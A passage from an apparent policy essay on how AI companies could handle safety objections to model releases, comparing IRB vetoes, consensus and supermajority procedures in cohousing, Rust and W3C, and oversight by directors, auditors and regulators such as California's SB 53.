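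### A veto that holds in medical research

Institutional review boards (IRBs) have been able to block American research on human subjects for decades. An IRB, which is usually part of the university or hospital that wants to run a study, examines the proposal before the study begins. Officials of the institution may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB", according to *Review by Institution*, section 46.112 of Title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. *Review by institution* in the eCFR, the code's online version, contains the same rule for research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

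The wording requires the institution to have the IRB's approval before a study starts, which is stronger than giving the IRB a power to refuse. The study has to wait if the IRB is still deliberating or has never seen the proposal, so nobody can avoid a veto by starting before the IRB meets.

Outside enforcement gives the rule much of its strength. No project may involve human subjects until the IRB has approved it and the institution has certified the approval to the government department concerned, according to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates institutions that run studies without approval, and its letters between 2013 and 2020 include findings against Boston University Medical Center, East Tennessee State University and the University of Texas at San Antonio. An IRB can also suspend a study that departs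 from the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. HHS checks the boards too, and in one case it found that the members at a meeting lacked the expertise to review the research.

These cases also show that institutions sometimes break the rule. But when they do, someone outside can find out and act, which is not the case when a company ignores a veto it wrote into its own policy.

The drawbacks are harder to measure, because nobody can count the treatments that a delayed or rejected study might have found. Like safety reviewers at an AI company, board members can expect more blame for approving a harmful study than for stopping a useful one, which may make them too cautious. Complaints about delay were serious enough that federal rules now require most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single IRB. This is evidence that duplicated reviews were a burden,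 but not of how much good research the veto itself has prevented.

Suppose an AI company adopts a similar arrangement, and its chief executive and safety body would each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones. If a release needs both approvals and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but the company holds back 19% of safe ones. If both rely on the same flawed test report and always make the same mistakes, 20% of dangerous models still get through and the second approval adds nothing, so a safety body needs its own sources of evidence as well as a vote.

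Competition is an important difference between the two fields. Every American institution that does federally funded research on people faces the same rule, so obeying it puts none of them at a disadvantage. An AI company that adopted a veto on its own would face delays while its competitors released their models. This is an argument for requiring a veto by law, and it helps explain why companies have not adopted one voluntarily.

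### The Deployment Safety Board

Years before most AI companies published release rules, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that came close to being a shared blocking body. They set up its processes in 2021, according to Microsoft's (2023) response to the British government's request for AI safety policies. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products, and they applied the process to several models, including GPT-4.

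According to later accounts, the companies were supposed to obtain a board's approval but did not always wait for it. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, published by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022 without telling them or getting the board's clearance. The article summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. On this account, Microsoft could proceed without overruling the board because it could already run the model on its own service.

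OpenAI's directors were poorly placed to correct this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell them about the Indian test. In winter 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

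A similar dispute came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her reported testimony does not establish that the model was released without review. Musk's lawyer, however, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about the company's alleged promises to remain a non-profit, so the verdict does not settle what happened in the safety reviews.

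If these accounts are right, the board had two problems more serious than its voting rules. A company could deploy a model before the board had decided, and the directors learned about the board's decisions from an executive whose plans depended on those decisions. The safety body could avoid the second problem by reporting to the directors itself.

The first calls for technical control. To control access to internal models, Stix and colleagues suggested borrowing from the dual-control systems that protect nuclear weapons, in which no one person can act alone. A developer could apply the same idea to releases by setting its servers to offer a model to customers only after both a company officer and the safety body had entered their authorisation. This would not stop a partner with its own copy of the model from offering it, unless the partner's servers had the same control.

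### Objections to a blocking power

Opponents worry first that a body able to block a release could stall, or hold out for changes that have little to do with the danger. The company could limit this by allowing blocks only for severe harms that its framework names, and by requiring written reasons, a technical basis for them and a condition that would lift the block. A deadline would also help, but whether the model is released or stays blocked by default when time runs out, one side can gain by stalling. One possible answer is to start the deadline period only when the safety body has the evidence it asked for, and to have the directors decide if the body then misses the deadline.

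Another objection is that a safety body with a formal veto may never block a release. A chief executive who knows that a committee can block a launch has a strong reason to choose agreeable members. Even independent members may hesitate, because a public refusal could cost the company a lot of money and damage their relations with colleagues, and they may save the veto for a worse case that never comes. Fixed terms and removal only for cause address part of this. Schuett and colleagues argued that nobody should be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. Even with these protections, a company may be able to abolish the body or move its work to other teams. Members might be less timid if they had smaller powers, such as restricting a launch to vetted users or delaying it for two weeks, because they would not have to choose between approval and a public confrontation.

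A developer can also avoid review by calling a release something else, such as a preview, a minor update or a limited test. Some exemptions are sensible, because no committee could review every small change, but they can exclude models that outsiders think deserve scrutiny. When security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 2025, the company maintained, according to CyberScoop, that its framework concentrates on deployments that might reach a new capability threshold. It also cited a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. A product team could use the same argument to avoid review of a model that needs it.

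The research rules deal with relabelling by basing the approval requirement on what researchers do. If a project begins without plans to involve human subjects and someone later proposes to include them, both the IRB and the government department must approve the change. An AI company could similarly require approval whenever a model reaches new users, gains new tools or loses a safeguard, whatever the company calls the change. The safety body would also need to decide doubtful cases itself and have access to a list of everything the company is running.

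The hardest objection concerns who should choose how much risk to accept. A company can check whether a safety body applied a definite limit correctly. But if the standard is as open to judgement as OpenAI's, members who can block a release are in effect setting the limit themselves. If they are more cautious than is best for society, fixed terms and written reasons will not correct their excess caution and may even protect it. Supporters can reply that the chief executive now has the same freedom and a stronger financial interest in the decision. The directors could reduce the problem by setting a more exact limit before anyone knows which model it will affect, and leaving the safety body to decide whether a release meets it.

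## The view that an objection should force a revised proposal, then a supermajority vote

On this view, a safety objection pauses a release for a limited time, during which those who want the release and those who object must try to write a revised proposal together. If they can't agree, the release committee votes, and the release goes ahead only with a supermajority, such as two thirds. Supporters of this procedure want to prevent an executive from overriding an objection on the day it arrives and a safety body from blocking a release indefinitely.

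No AI developer is known to use this procedure for its releases. The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI don't require negotiation with an objector or a supermajority vote. The closest match is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can propose changes but is only advisory. The working examples come from housing communities, software projects and web standards, where mistakes do far less harm than releasing a dangerous model might.

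### Why make both sides negotiate

Under this procedure, anyone who blocks a plan must help revise it, whereas a reviewer with a veto can reject a plan without saying what would make it acceptable. Objectors must turn a general worry into a condition that someone could meet. They must also listen to the reply, and some will discover from it that they misread the test results.

The procedure also requires the majority to hold a round of meetings with the objectors before the vote, even if it expects to win. Otherwise, seven members of a committee could outvote two immediately without having to find out what the two know, even if the two ran the tests.

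The wait also gives the majority a reason to compromise. Suppose changing the plan would cost the company *C*, waiting for the final vote would cost *D*, and losing that vote, which has probability *f*, would cost *L*. A company that looked only at its own costs would change the plan whenever *C* is less than *D* + *fL*. If four weeks of delay cost $4 million, and the company sees a 10% chance of losing the vote at a cost of $30 million, it would accept changes that cost less than $7 million, such as a $2 million test, but refuse a $20 million monitoring system.

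The merits of the objection affect this sum only through *f*, the chance that enough colleagues will vote against the plan. A groundless objection causes the same delay as a sound one. If the majority is certain to win the vote, it will concede only as much as it would to avoid the delay, even when the objection is sound.

Experience with unlimited blocks explains why supporters insist on a final vote. Diana Leafe Christian (2012), a consultant to communal housing groups, described a community she called Green Meadow, where any member could block a proposal. For years one member threatened to block proposals, and people stopped bringing forward ideas she might oppose. Attendance at meetings fell from 25 or 30 to eight or nine. This is one anonymous case, and Christian was using it to argue against unanimity. Bressen (2012), who teaches consensus methods, replied in *Busting the Myth, or Changing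 the Terms?* that groups like this usually help to create the problem by avoiding conflict with the difficult member, but agreed that any system that allows blocks needs some check on bad ones.

### The N Street method

The best-known version of the procedure comes from N Street Cohousing, a community of neighbours in Davis, California, who make decisions together at meetings. Kevin Wolf, one of the community's founders, devised this version.

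In the older version, which Christian described in *How the "N Street Consensus Method" Helps N Street Cohousing Thrive*, a proposal passed if nobody blocked it. Anyone who blocked it had to organise up to six small meetings within three months, where blockers and supporters tried to write a new proposal to address the same problem. If they succeeded, the new proposal went to the whole community. If they failed, or if the meetings never took place, the original came back and needed votes from 75% of the members present. A blocker could therefore force a vote without organising any meetings.

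N Street Cohousing adopted its current rules in June 2019. Under its *Consensus Process*, the procedure starts only when at least 75% of those voting support a proposal and someone in the minority wants to block it. A proposal with less support doesn't pass, but its proposers can return with a revised one. Members who missed the meeting have two weeks after the notes are published to block a decision.

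The blocker and the proposer first meet to clarify the proposal and the concern. If that does not settle the matter, the blocker must be willing to arrange and attend at least three resolution meetings within two months, the first within a month. If they reach a compromise, it gets priority at the next community meeting. After three failed meetings, either side can call for a final vote, though they can keep talking as long as both want to. The final vote needs two thirds in favour and at least ten people present, and nobody can block the result.

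Lowering the threshold from 75% to two thirds made proposals harder to block. If five of 20 voters oppose a proposal, they must persuade two more neighbours to block it under the 2019 rule, compared with one under the older rule.

An AI company may find the defaults the most useful part of the 2019 rules. If the blocker does not try to organise a first meeting within a month of the notes going out, the proposal passes. If the proposer does not cooperate in scheduling the meetings, the approval lapses and the proposer has to put the item on the agenda again. Neither side can therefore win by refusing to meet. But the rules don't appoint anyone to judge who stopped cooperating, so two people who blame each other for a missed meeting would both have a claim to win by default.

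Wolf estimated that members had blocked about 12 proposals in nearly 25 years, and that only two or three of these disputes went to the formal meetings. In each of those cases, the two sides agreed on a new proposal by the second meeting. Members settled the rest informally, often because people only needed more time to clear up their assumptions.

This is weak evidence. It is a recollection by the man who designed the method, passed on by a consultant who recommends it. Christian's two accounts also differ slightly. Her magazine article reports exactly two uses and four small meetings, while her handout gives two or three uses and about six meetings. Both describe the older rules. If every dispute ended in agreement, the community never held a fallback vote, so its record cannot show how a majority behaves once it has the votes to win.

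The low number of blocks is also hard to interpret. Christian reports that one newcomer blocked a proposal, then withdrew the block after learning about the required meetings, saying that they wouldn't have blocked it had they known. She presents this as an example of the meetings deterring a frivolous block. That may be right, but the meetings would also deter a busy person with a good reason to block.

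Experience in other communities offers a little more support. In the 1990s, cohousing groups wrote supermajority fallbacks into their bylaws to satisfy banks, and Bressen recalled fearing that they might stop working patiently towards agreement. More than a decade later, Bressen had found that they worked at it as much as other groups did and rarely used the fallback. This is one practitioner's impression, though it covers many groups and runs against the practitioner's earlier fear. Votes could still be rare because objectors give up early when they expect to lose.

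Heartwood Cohousing in Colorado adopted a modified N Street process after a dispute over what many members saw as an inappropriate block. Thomson (2020), a member, explained on a cohousing email list that the two sides have two months to agree on a revision, with four meetings recommended. If they fail, the original proposal needs the votes of 80% of the members present to pass. According to Thomson's notes from the time, a drawback is that the objector's concerns "might not be given serious consideration". The only remedy in the notes is for members to be "super diligent" in considering those concerns.

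### Objections in software and web standards

Some software projects let an objection stand if one other person supports it, instead of counting votes. Josh Triplett proposed such a rule in December 2020 for the Bytecode Alliance, an industry group that develops open-source software, in a discussion titled *Define a process for resolving disagreements*. Anyone with a stake in a proposal could object, and a minimum period of discussion would follow. After that, the objection could stand indefinitely, but only if at least one other stakeholder seconded it. A seconder would need to think the objection had some merit and was worth hearing further, but would not have to agree with it. An objector who found no seconder could write a dissenting opinion for the project's records and would then accept the decision. Triplett did not say how long the discussion should last, and the thread shows no decision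 to adopt the idea.

The team that designs the Rust programming language uses a rule of this kind. Its important decisions go through a final comment period (FCP), which the Rust Project says lasts ten calendar days. Under the team's *FCP decisions*, revised in April 2026, a team member or adviser can raise a blocking concern, and the decision cannot become final until someone resolves it. The objector must explain the concern constructively, be reasonably available to discuss it and write a summary if asked.

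If the objector won't withdraw the concern, someone else can propose a written resolution. The resolution must summarise the concern well enough for the objector to recognise it, list any changes to the plan, and explain why any part of the concern remains unaddressed. Few procedures come so close to requiring an answer to the substance of an objection. The team then considers the resolution. A member can block it too, but only with the support of a second member, who need only think that the discussion has moved too fast. If the resolution changes the original proposal, the comment period starts again.

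According to the Rust lang team's *PR #360 Rationale*, the team wanted two members, but not one, to be able to hold up all the others. The ideal team has four to eight members, so two objectors are between a quarter and half of it. The team found it hard to choose between the principles of valuing dissent and of shipping imperfect designs and improving them later, but it favoured the second. Triplett, who had proposed the Bytecode Alliance's rule, dissented.

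Rust reserves this procedure for commitments that are hard to reverse. The Rust lang team explains that a single member can start or stop an experiment and that colleagues cannot block the decision, though any of them can escalate it to the full procedure. An AI developer could similarly distinguish between a small hosted trial and the release of a model's weights.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, takes the final decision away from the group that made the proposal. W3C (2023) lets any individual file a Formal Objection, which must give reasons and should suggest changes, even vague ones, that would resolve it. Staff investigate and try to broker agreement. If they fail, they have 90 days from the objection to start forming a W3C Council, which should convene within another 45 days. The Council aims for unanimity but can decide by simple majority.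 If it takes longer than 45 days, its chair must tell the members why. Its report should address each of the objector's arguments and must include any minority opinion. W3C revised its process in August 2025 but kept the Council.

W3C considered letting its member organisations vote on every objection, but decided against it partly because a vote would turn each objection into a "political campaign", as W3C (2023) explained when it introduced the Council. The warning also applies to a release committee, because people who expect a vote may spend the negotiating period counting supporters instead of reading test results. The Council's members come mainly from two elected boards, one concerned with procedure and the other with technology.

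In one case at W3C, a group revised its proposal before the Council ruled on the remaining objection. Apple, Google and Mozilla had objected to a new charter for the group, which sets standards for subtitles. They feared that the wording would let a feature become a standard after only one working implementation, when W3C normally expects two. Google withdrew its objection after agreeing on a change with the group. The Council then suggested further wording, the group eventually accepted all of it, and Apple withdrew too. Mozilla still thought the text was too weak, but the Council overruled it by consensus, according to W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023). One of the Council's reasons was that staff and members could still insist on two implementations at a later stage.

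Mozilla lost, but the objections had already improved the charter. The case lasted 396 days, and an AI model could be obsolete in that time. Staff took 215 days to start forming the Council, against a limit of 90. The Council then took 37 days to convene and 144 days to reach a decision, which had a target of 45. W3C had set deadlines but attached almost no consequence to missing them.

By mid-2026 W3C had listed ten cases under its formal Council rules, not counting five earlier experimental ones. Councils overruled objections in five cases and upheld an objection in one. In three others, all the eligible members adopted the staff's recommendation without a full Council, and in the last they passed the decision to the chief executive. One success in ten understates what objectors achieve, because an objection that leads to an agreed change never reaches a Council.

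The only successful objection came from one member organisation, which opposed retiring a standard for making phones vibrate. Staff had recommended overruling the objection in W3C's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025), but the Council upheld it, as Le Hégaret announced for W3C in September 2025. The Council also encouraged the group responsible to address the privacy concerns that had prompted the plan. A lone objector can evidently win if the people judging the objection are not the ones who made the proposal.

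An objection that is overruled can still lead to better rules. In 2026 someone objected to a web standard that relied on a document people had to pay to read. The W3C Council unanimously overruled the objection because removing the document would have excluded important government-issued credentials (*Council Report on the Formal Objection to the use of Normative References*, 2026). But the Council agreed that paywalled documents were a problem, and recommended requiring groups that want to use one to document why they need it and who would be shut out. An AI company that overruled an objection to a rushed test could likewise change its testing rules for the next model.

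### A nine-member committee splits 7 to 2

Suppose a committee of nine decides on an AI company's model releases and adopts the 2019 N Street rules, but cuts the two months to 28 days. A product team wants to offer a new model to all customers through the company's own servers. The testers had planned ten days of biosecurity tests to see whether the model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work, but they stopped after four because the launch team needed the computers. The results so far are reassuring, and the committee votes 7 to 2 for release.

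Seven of nine is 78%, which is above the 75% trigger, so the objection stops the launch and starts the timed process. By day 3, the two objectors have stated in writing that the six missing days of testing covered long tasks with scientific software, where the model has improved most, and that nobody can infer those results from the short tasks. They do not claim that the model is dangerous. Their condition is that the testers finish before the model is released to everyone.

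At the first meeting, on day 7, the product team offers to finish the tests after the launch and withdraw the model if the results are bad. The objectors reply that withdrawal would not take back instructions that users had already saved. On day 14 the two sides draft a revised plan, under which the testers get their computers back immediately. Once they finish testing, the company will give 50 vetted organisations access to the model, with a filter on biological questions, and the committee will vote again before general release. One objector accepts this plan, but the other wants to see the test results first.

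The testers finish on day 20. They find that the model is more helpful on the long tasks than on the short ones, and that the filter misses some requests it should stop. At the third meeting, on day 21, the product team agrees to strengthen the filter and test it again before anyone gets access. The remaining objector still doubts that the filter will stop determined users. On day 28 the committee approves the revised plan by 8 votes to 1, and the objector attaches a written dissent.

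In this case, the objection changed the plan for a good reason. If the tests had found nothing, the false block would have delayed the company by up to four weeks, but the objectors would still have been right to ask.

If the product team had refused every change, the original plan would have come back on day 28 and needed six votes to pass. The two objectors could have blocked it only by persuading two colleagues, leaving it one vote short at 5 to 4. A lone objector would have had to persuade three. The table applies several of the rules to the same committee, with all nine members voting.

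| Rule | Requirement to go ahead | Colleagues a lone objector must win over | Colleagues two objectors must win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| N Street, older version | 75%, or seven votes | Two | One |
| N Street, 2019 version | Two thirds, or six votes | Three | Two |
| Heartwood | 80%, or eight votes | One | None |
| Rust, and the Bytecode Alliance proposal | No seconded objection | One | None |

The same two people could therefore stop the release at Heartwood or on the Rust team, but at N Street they would have to persuade other members. The best share depends on how often members misjudge a model and on how the voting rule affects their discussion. But if a company adopts two thirds, a pair of biosecurity specialists can't stop a release unless two colleagues, who may know much less biology, agree with them.

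Small drafting details can change the result. Six of nine is slightly less than 66.7%, so a rule that required 66.7% would need a seventh vote. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body that also votes when its groups can't agree, requires 66%, which six of nine satisfies. A company can avoid the problem by specifying the number of votes instead of a percentage. It also needs a rule for abstentions. If two of the seven supporters abstain, the plan fails under a rule that requires six votes, but passes if the two-thirds threshold applies only to votes cast. N Street's 75% test also counts only votes cast.

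Oddly, the N Street thresholds also let three opponents out of nine defeat a plan in the first vote but not in the second. A first vote of 6 to 3 falls short of 75%, so the plan fails without any negotiation. But if the first vote is 7 to 2 and the objectors then win over one colleague, the plan passes the second vote by 6 to 3. A company might defend the higher first threshold as a way to send back plans that aren't ready. Otherwise it should use the same threshold for both votes, or objectors will put their effort into lobbying before the first meeting, when nobody has yet had to respond to their objections.

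Some disputes have no middle position, and W3C accepts in its guidance on objections that some questions are yes-or-no decisions. In the example, limited access would have offered less protection if the plan had been to publish the weights, because any of the 50 organisations could have leaked them. Negotiators may also agree on a change that both sides accept but that does little to reduce the danger, such as a two-week delay with no new tests.

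### How either side could game the rules

The simplest way for a majority to abuse the procedure is to attend all three meetings, reject every suggestion and win the vote on day 28. N Street's rules penalise a proposer who won't schedule meetings, but not one who attends them with no intention of changing the proposal. No rule can force people to be persuaded, but a company can refuse to count a meeting unless the proposers have first answered the objection in writing, in the form that Rust requires, and supplied the test results that the objectors asked for. The final vote would wait until three meetings had counted. To stop objectors from using this rule to stall, the company should require them, in the first week, to list the evidence they want, and allow later additions only if new results justify them.

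W3C's delays suggest that every deadline also needs a consequence. If the product team misses one, its approval should lapse. If the objectors miss one without good reason, the committee should move to the final vote. This is milder than N Street's default, under which the proposal passes, and it suits a dangerous product better because a model should not be released just because one person failed to arrange a meeting. If nobody has called the vote by the end of day 28, the model's release status should not change.

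A team that loses can try again with the same plan. Under the 2019 N Street rules, a proposer whose approval has lapsed must put the item back on the agenda but need not change it. By then, objectors may be absent or tired of arguing. Christian's article uses consensus trainer Tim Hartnett's phrase "decision by endurance" for contests that the more stubborn side wins. Rust expects anyone who wants to reverse a settled decision to bring new experience, new information or a reasoned change of mind. A release committee could require the same. The team would have to list what had changed in the plan or the evidence since the last vote, and the old objection would carry over until someone answered it. If nothing had changed, the plan would have to wait, perhaps for 60 days.

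Proposers can make so many small changes that objectors must keep starting again, and objectors can raise a new objection to each revision so that the plan never reaches a vote. Rust restarts the clock after every change, which gives people a fair chance to read the new version but makes both tactics easier. The committee could accept objections to a revised plan only if they concern the parts that changed or present new evidence about the rest. It could also keep the original clock running unless the revision increases access or removes a safeguard.

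At Heartwood, the final vote is on the original plan, so a product team can withdraw every concession it made during the talks by letting the talks fail. On day 28 of the example, the team could have gone back to proposing a general launch without the stronger filter. The better rule is that the committee votes on the latest version, including every change the proposers have accepted in writing. Teams may then be slower to make offers, so the rule should let them label an early idea as tentative.

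Procedures like N Street's can also wear objectors out. The blocker has to arrange the meetings, which is reasonable among neighbours with roughly equal amounts of free time. An employee who objects to a release has other work to do and cannot order a week of computing time to support the objection. If the company also expects that person to find the remedy, many will decide not to object. A company could limit the objector's duties to explaining the concern, attending the meetings and saying what would resolve it, even if the answer is that nobody knows how to do that yet. A secretary from outside the product team would schedule the meetings and record who cooperated. The company would pay for the tests and give the objector working hours for the case. W3C already has its staff investigate and interview the parties, although the objector still has to make a convincing argument.

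N Street's default is also risky inside a company. A proposal passes if the blocker stops pursuing the objection, so a manager can end an objection by moving the blocker to another project. The objection should therefore belong to the committee once someone files it. If its author leaves or falls ill, another member can take it over, and if nobody does, the secretary presents it at the final vote.

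Finally, management can change who votes. Suppose the objectors have won over two colleagues, leaving five members for the plan and four against, short of the required two thirds. The chief executive would have to add three supporters to the committee to reach two thirds, which would be hard to do quietly, but replacing just one opponent with a supporter would also be enough. W3C prevents this by fixing the membership of each Council when it forms, so later elections do not affect the case. A release committee could fix its membership on the day a team submits its plan and bar substitutes until the final vote.

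A developer could still pack the committee slowly, through a year of ordinary appointments. If two members of a W3C Council share an affiliation and vote the same way, their ballots count as one, which stops a large company from gaining extra weight through its staff. An AI developer could cap the number of committee members from its product teams, or count people who report to the same senior manager as one vote. But everyone on the committee has the same employer, and in most companies the chief executive ultimately decides who is promoted or dismissed. N Street's members, by contrast, could vote against a neighbour's plan without risking their jobs.

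## The view that unresolved objections should go to people outside management

Even a supermajority rule leaves the decision with people who work for the same company. Supporters of outside review would let staff and managers try to settle a safety objection first, then send any unresolved dispute to someone who neither reports to the chief executive nor profits from the launch. That could be a committee of directors, an outside auditor or a government regulator.

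They argue that everyone in an AI company is under pressure to meet the launch date, because revenue depends on it. This includes the safety reviewers as well as the product team and the chief executive, since reviewers may own shares and need the same managers' support for promotions and computing time. A second internal committee would therefore be a poor check on the first, because it is likely to misjudge the same models. Outsiders will often know less, but their mistakes have different causes. Objectors who lose also have less reason to suspect that money decided the matter if the judge had nothing to gain. And because the company would settle most objections itself, the outsiders would have time to study the few serious ones.

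The value of such a route to an objector depends on details such as who may use it and whether the release is held until the objection is answered. The existing routes are weak on most of these.

### Directors and trustees

OpenAI's directors formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman and five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later the company made it an independent oversight committee without Altman or the employees, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Together with the full board, the committee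 gained authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI places the committee in the nonprofit and confirms that it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract was to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding those matters. The nonprofit must also notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority. This makes it hard to weaken the committee quietly, although the nonprofit is required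 only to give notice, not to get permission.

The committee is less separate from the company than its powers suggest. Its chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found that every other director of the nonprofit did. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that OpenAI agreed to have, within a year, at least two directors who served only the nonprofit. It appears to have met that condition by appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation also put Christiano on the safety committee and said he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his government job.

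Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model many other times, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that people outside management can slow a release, but weaker evidence about how they handle objections, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, what worried the committee, or whether an employee's objection prompted any of the delays.

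Employees have no published right to bring a case to the committee, though company leaders brief it on major releases and it meets representatives of the safety teams. OpenAI promises to track and investigate employees' reports of suspected breaches of its Preparedness Framework. But neither of its published frameworks sends unresolved objections to the committee, sets a deadline for a response or requires anyone to tell the objector the outcome. The approval right might make every major launch wait for the committee, much as medical research waits for an institutional review board. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers.

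At Anthropic, an objector's words are more likely to reach people outside management. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. They can read the internal criticism of each Risk Report in full, but only after management has ruled on it. If they think management ruled badly, their main remedy is to choose different directors, which takes far longer than a release.

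### Outside auditors

In September 2026 President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have auditors a month before there is a common standard for them to apply.

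The announced dates do not require a release to wait for an audit or let an employee bring a dispute to the auditor. Either rule would matter more to an objector than the hiring of an auditor. An auditor is well suited to questions of fact. If a company cut its biosecurity tests short, an auditor can establish that from the records and report that the evidence is incomplete. But an auditor has no special authority to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again.

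Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model before release, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff, that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. It also calls for enough computing power and documentation and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. An evaluator with that much access could test an objector's claim directly, although the Code leaves the release decision with the company.

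OpenAI's commitments are looser. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Its 2026 governance framework says the company "may" seek input from outside experts. Not For Private Gain compared this unfavourably with the older Preparedness Framework, but that document also promises outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testing is available. In October 2026 the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

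Secrecy can also limit what an outside assessment achieves. According to TMD's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, an earlier federal framework for testing models, separate from the accord, is open only to the participating companies. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected that the public can't examine the tests or the results. An employee whose objection led to a secret finding might never learn whether the evaluators agreed.

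### Regulators

California's SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage risk report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can also report violations of SB 53. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Other employees in California have similar protection when they report that their company has broken a law.

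SB 53 also requires large developers, defined partly by annual revenue above $500 million, to let risk staff report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. This helps objectors, who elsewhere may hear nothing. But a company could release the model in the second month of an investigation and still comply by truthfully reporting for six months that the investigation continues.

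SB 53 also makes a company's published safety framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who can show that a release would breach the framework therefore has legal grounds for an objection. OpenAI's binding document is its newer governance framework, which commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. It would be much easier to prove that OpenAI skipped a promised step than that it misjudged the risk. It is unclear whether the framework's reference to the Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group's procedures enforceable too.

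New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it broadly similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days California normally allows. The EU Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. All these deadlines are for companies reporting incidents that have already happened, and none requires a regulator to answer an employee who thinks one is about to happen.

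Companies that sign the EU Code also agree to let staff challenge risk decisions, to keep risk managers independent, and not to retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The European AI Office has an online tool for such reports. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive.

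A law can protect someone who reports a danger without requiring anyone to decide whether that person is right. Suppose a reviewer in California tells the Attorney General on Monday that a model due for release on Friday could help an amateur make a pathogen. SB 53 makes it illegal to dismiss the reviewer for this, but it does not require the Attorney General to reach a view by Friday or the company to wait. The company can release the model on schedule, with the objection unanswered, without anyone breaking the law. A duty to decide would need a named decision-maker, a deadline and a default outcome if the deadline passes.

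| Route | Who can use it | What triggers it | Deadline for an answer | Does the release wait? | Does the objector learn the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee itself; staff have no published right to bring a case | A briefing on a major release, or the committee's own questions | None published | Yes, if the committee demands it | No published duty |
| Anthropic's Trust | Staff who criticise a draft Risk Report | A report every three to six months | None published | Not for the Trust | Only through the company's general explanation |
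| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies that hire them | No trigger announced for a disputed release | None announced | No rule announced | No rule announced |
| SB 53, report to the Attorney General | Risk staff; other employees for breaches of law | Reasonable belief in a catastrophic danger or a breach | None | No | No duty |
| SB 53, anonymous internal channel | Risk staff at large developers | Good-faith belief in such a danger or breach | Monthly updates, but no final date | No | Progress and any action taken |
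| RAISE Act, incident reports | The company | A safety incident | 72 hours for the company's report | No | No duty |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | People who work for a signatory | Reasonable grounds to suspect a systemic risk | None in the Code | No | No duty in the Code |

Employees have no right to use any existing route that can hold a release. OpenAI's committee is the only one that clearly can.

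### A proposal that joins dissent to a pause

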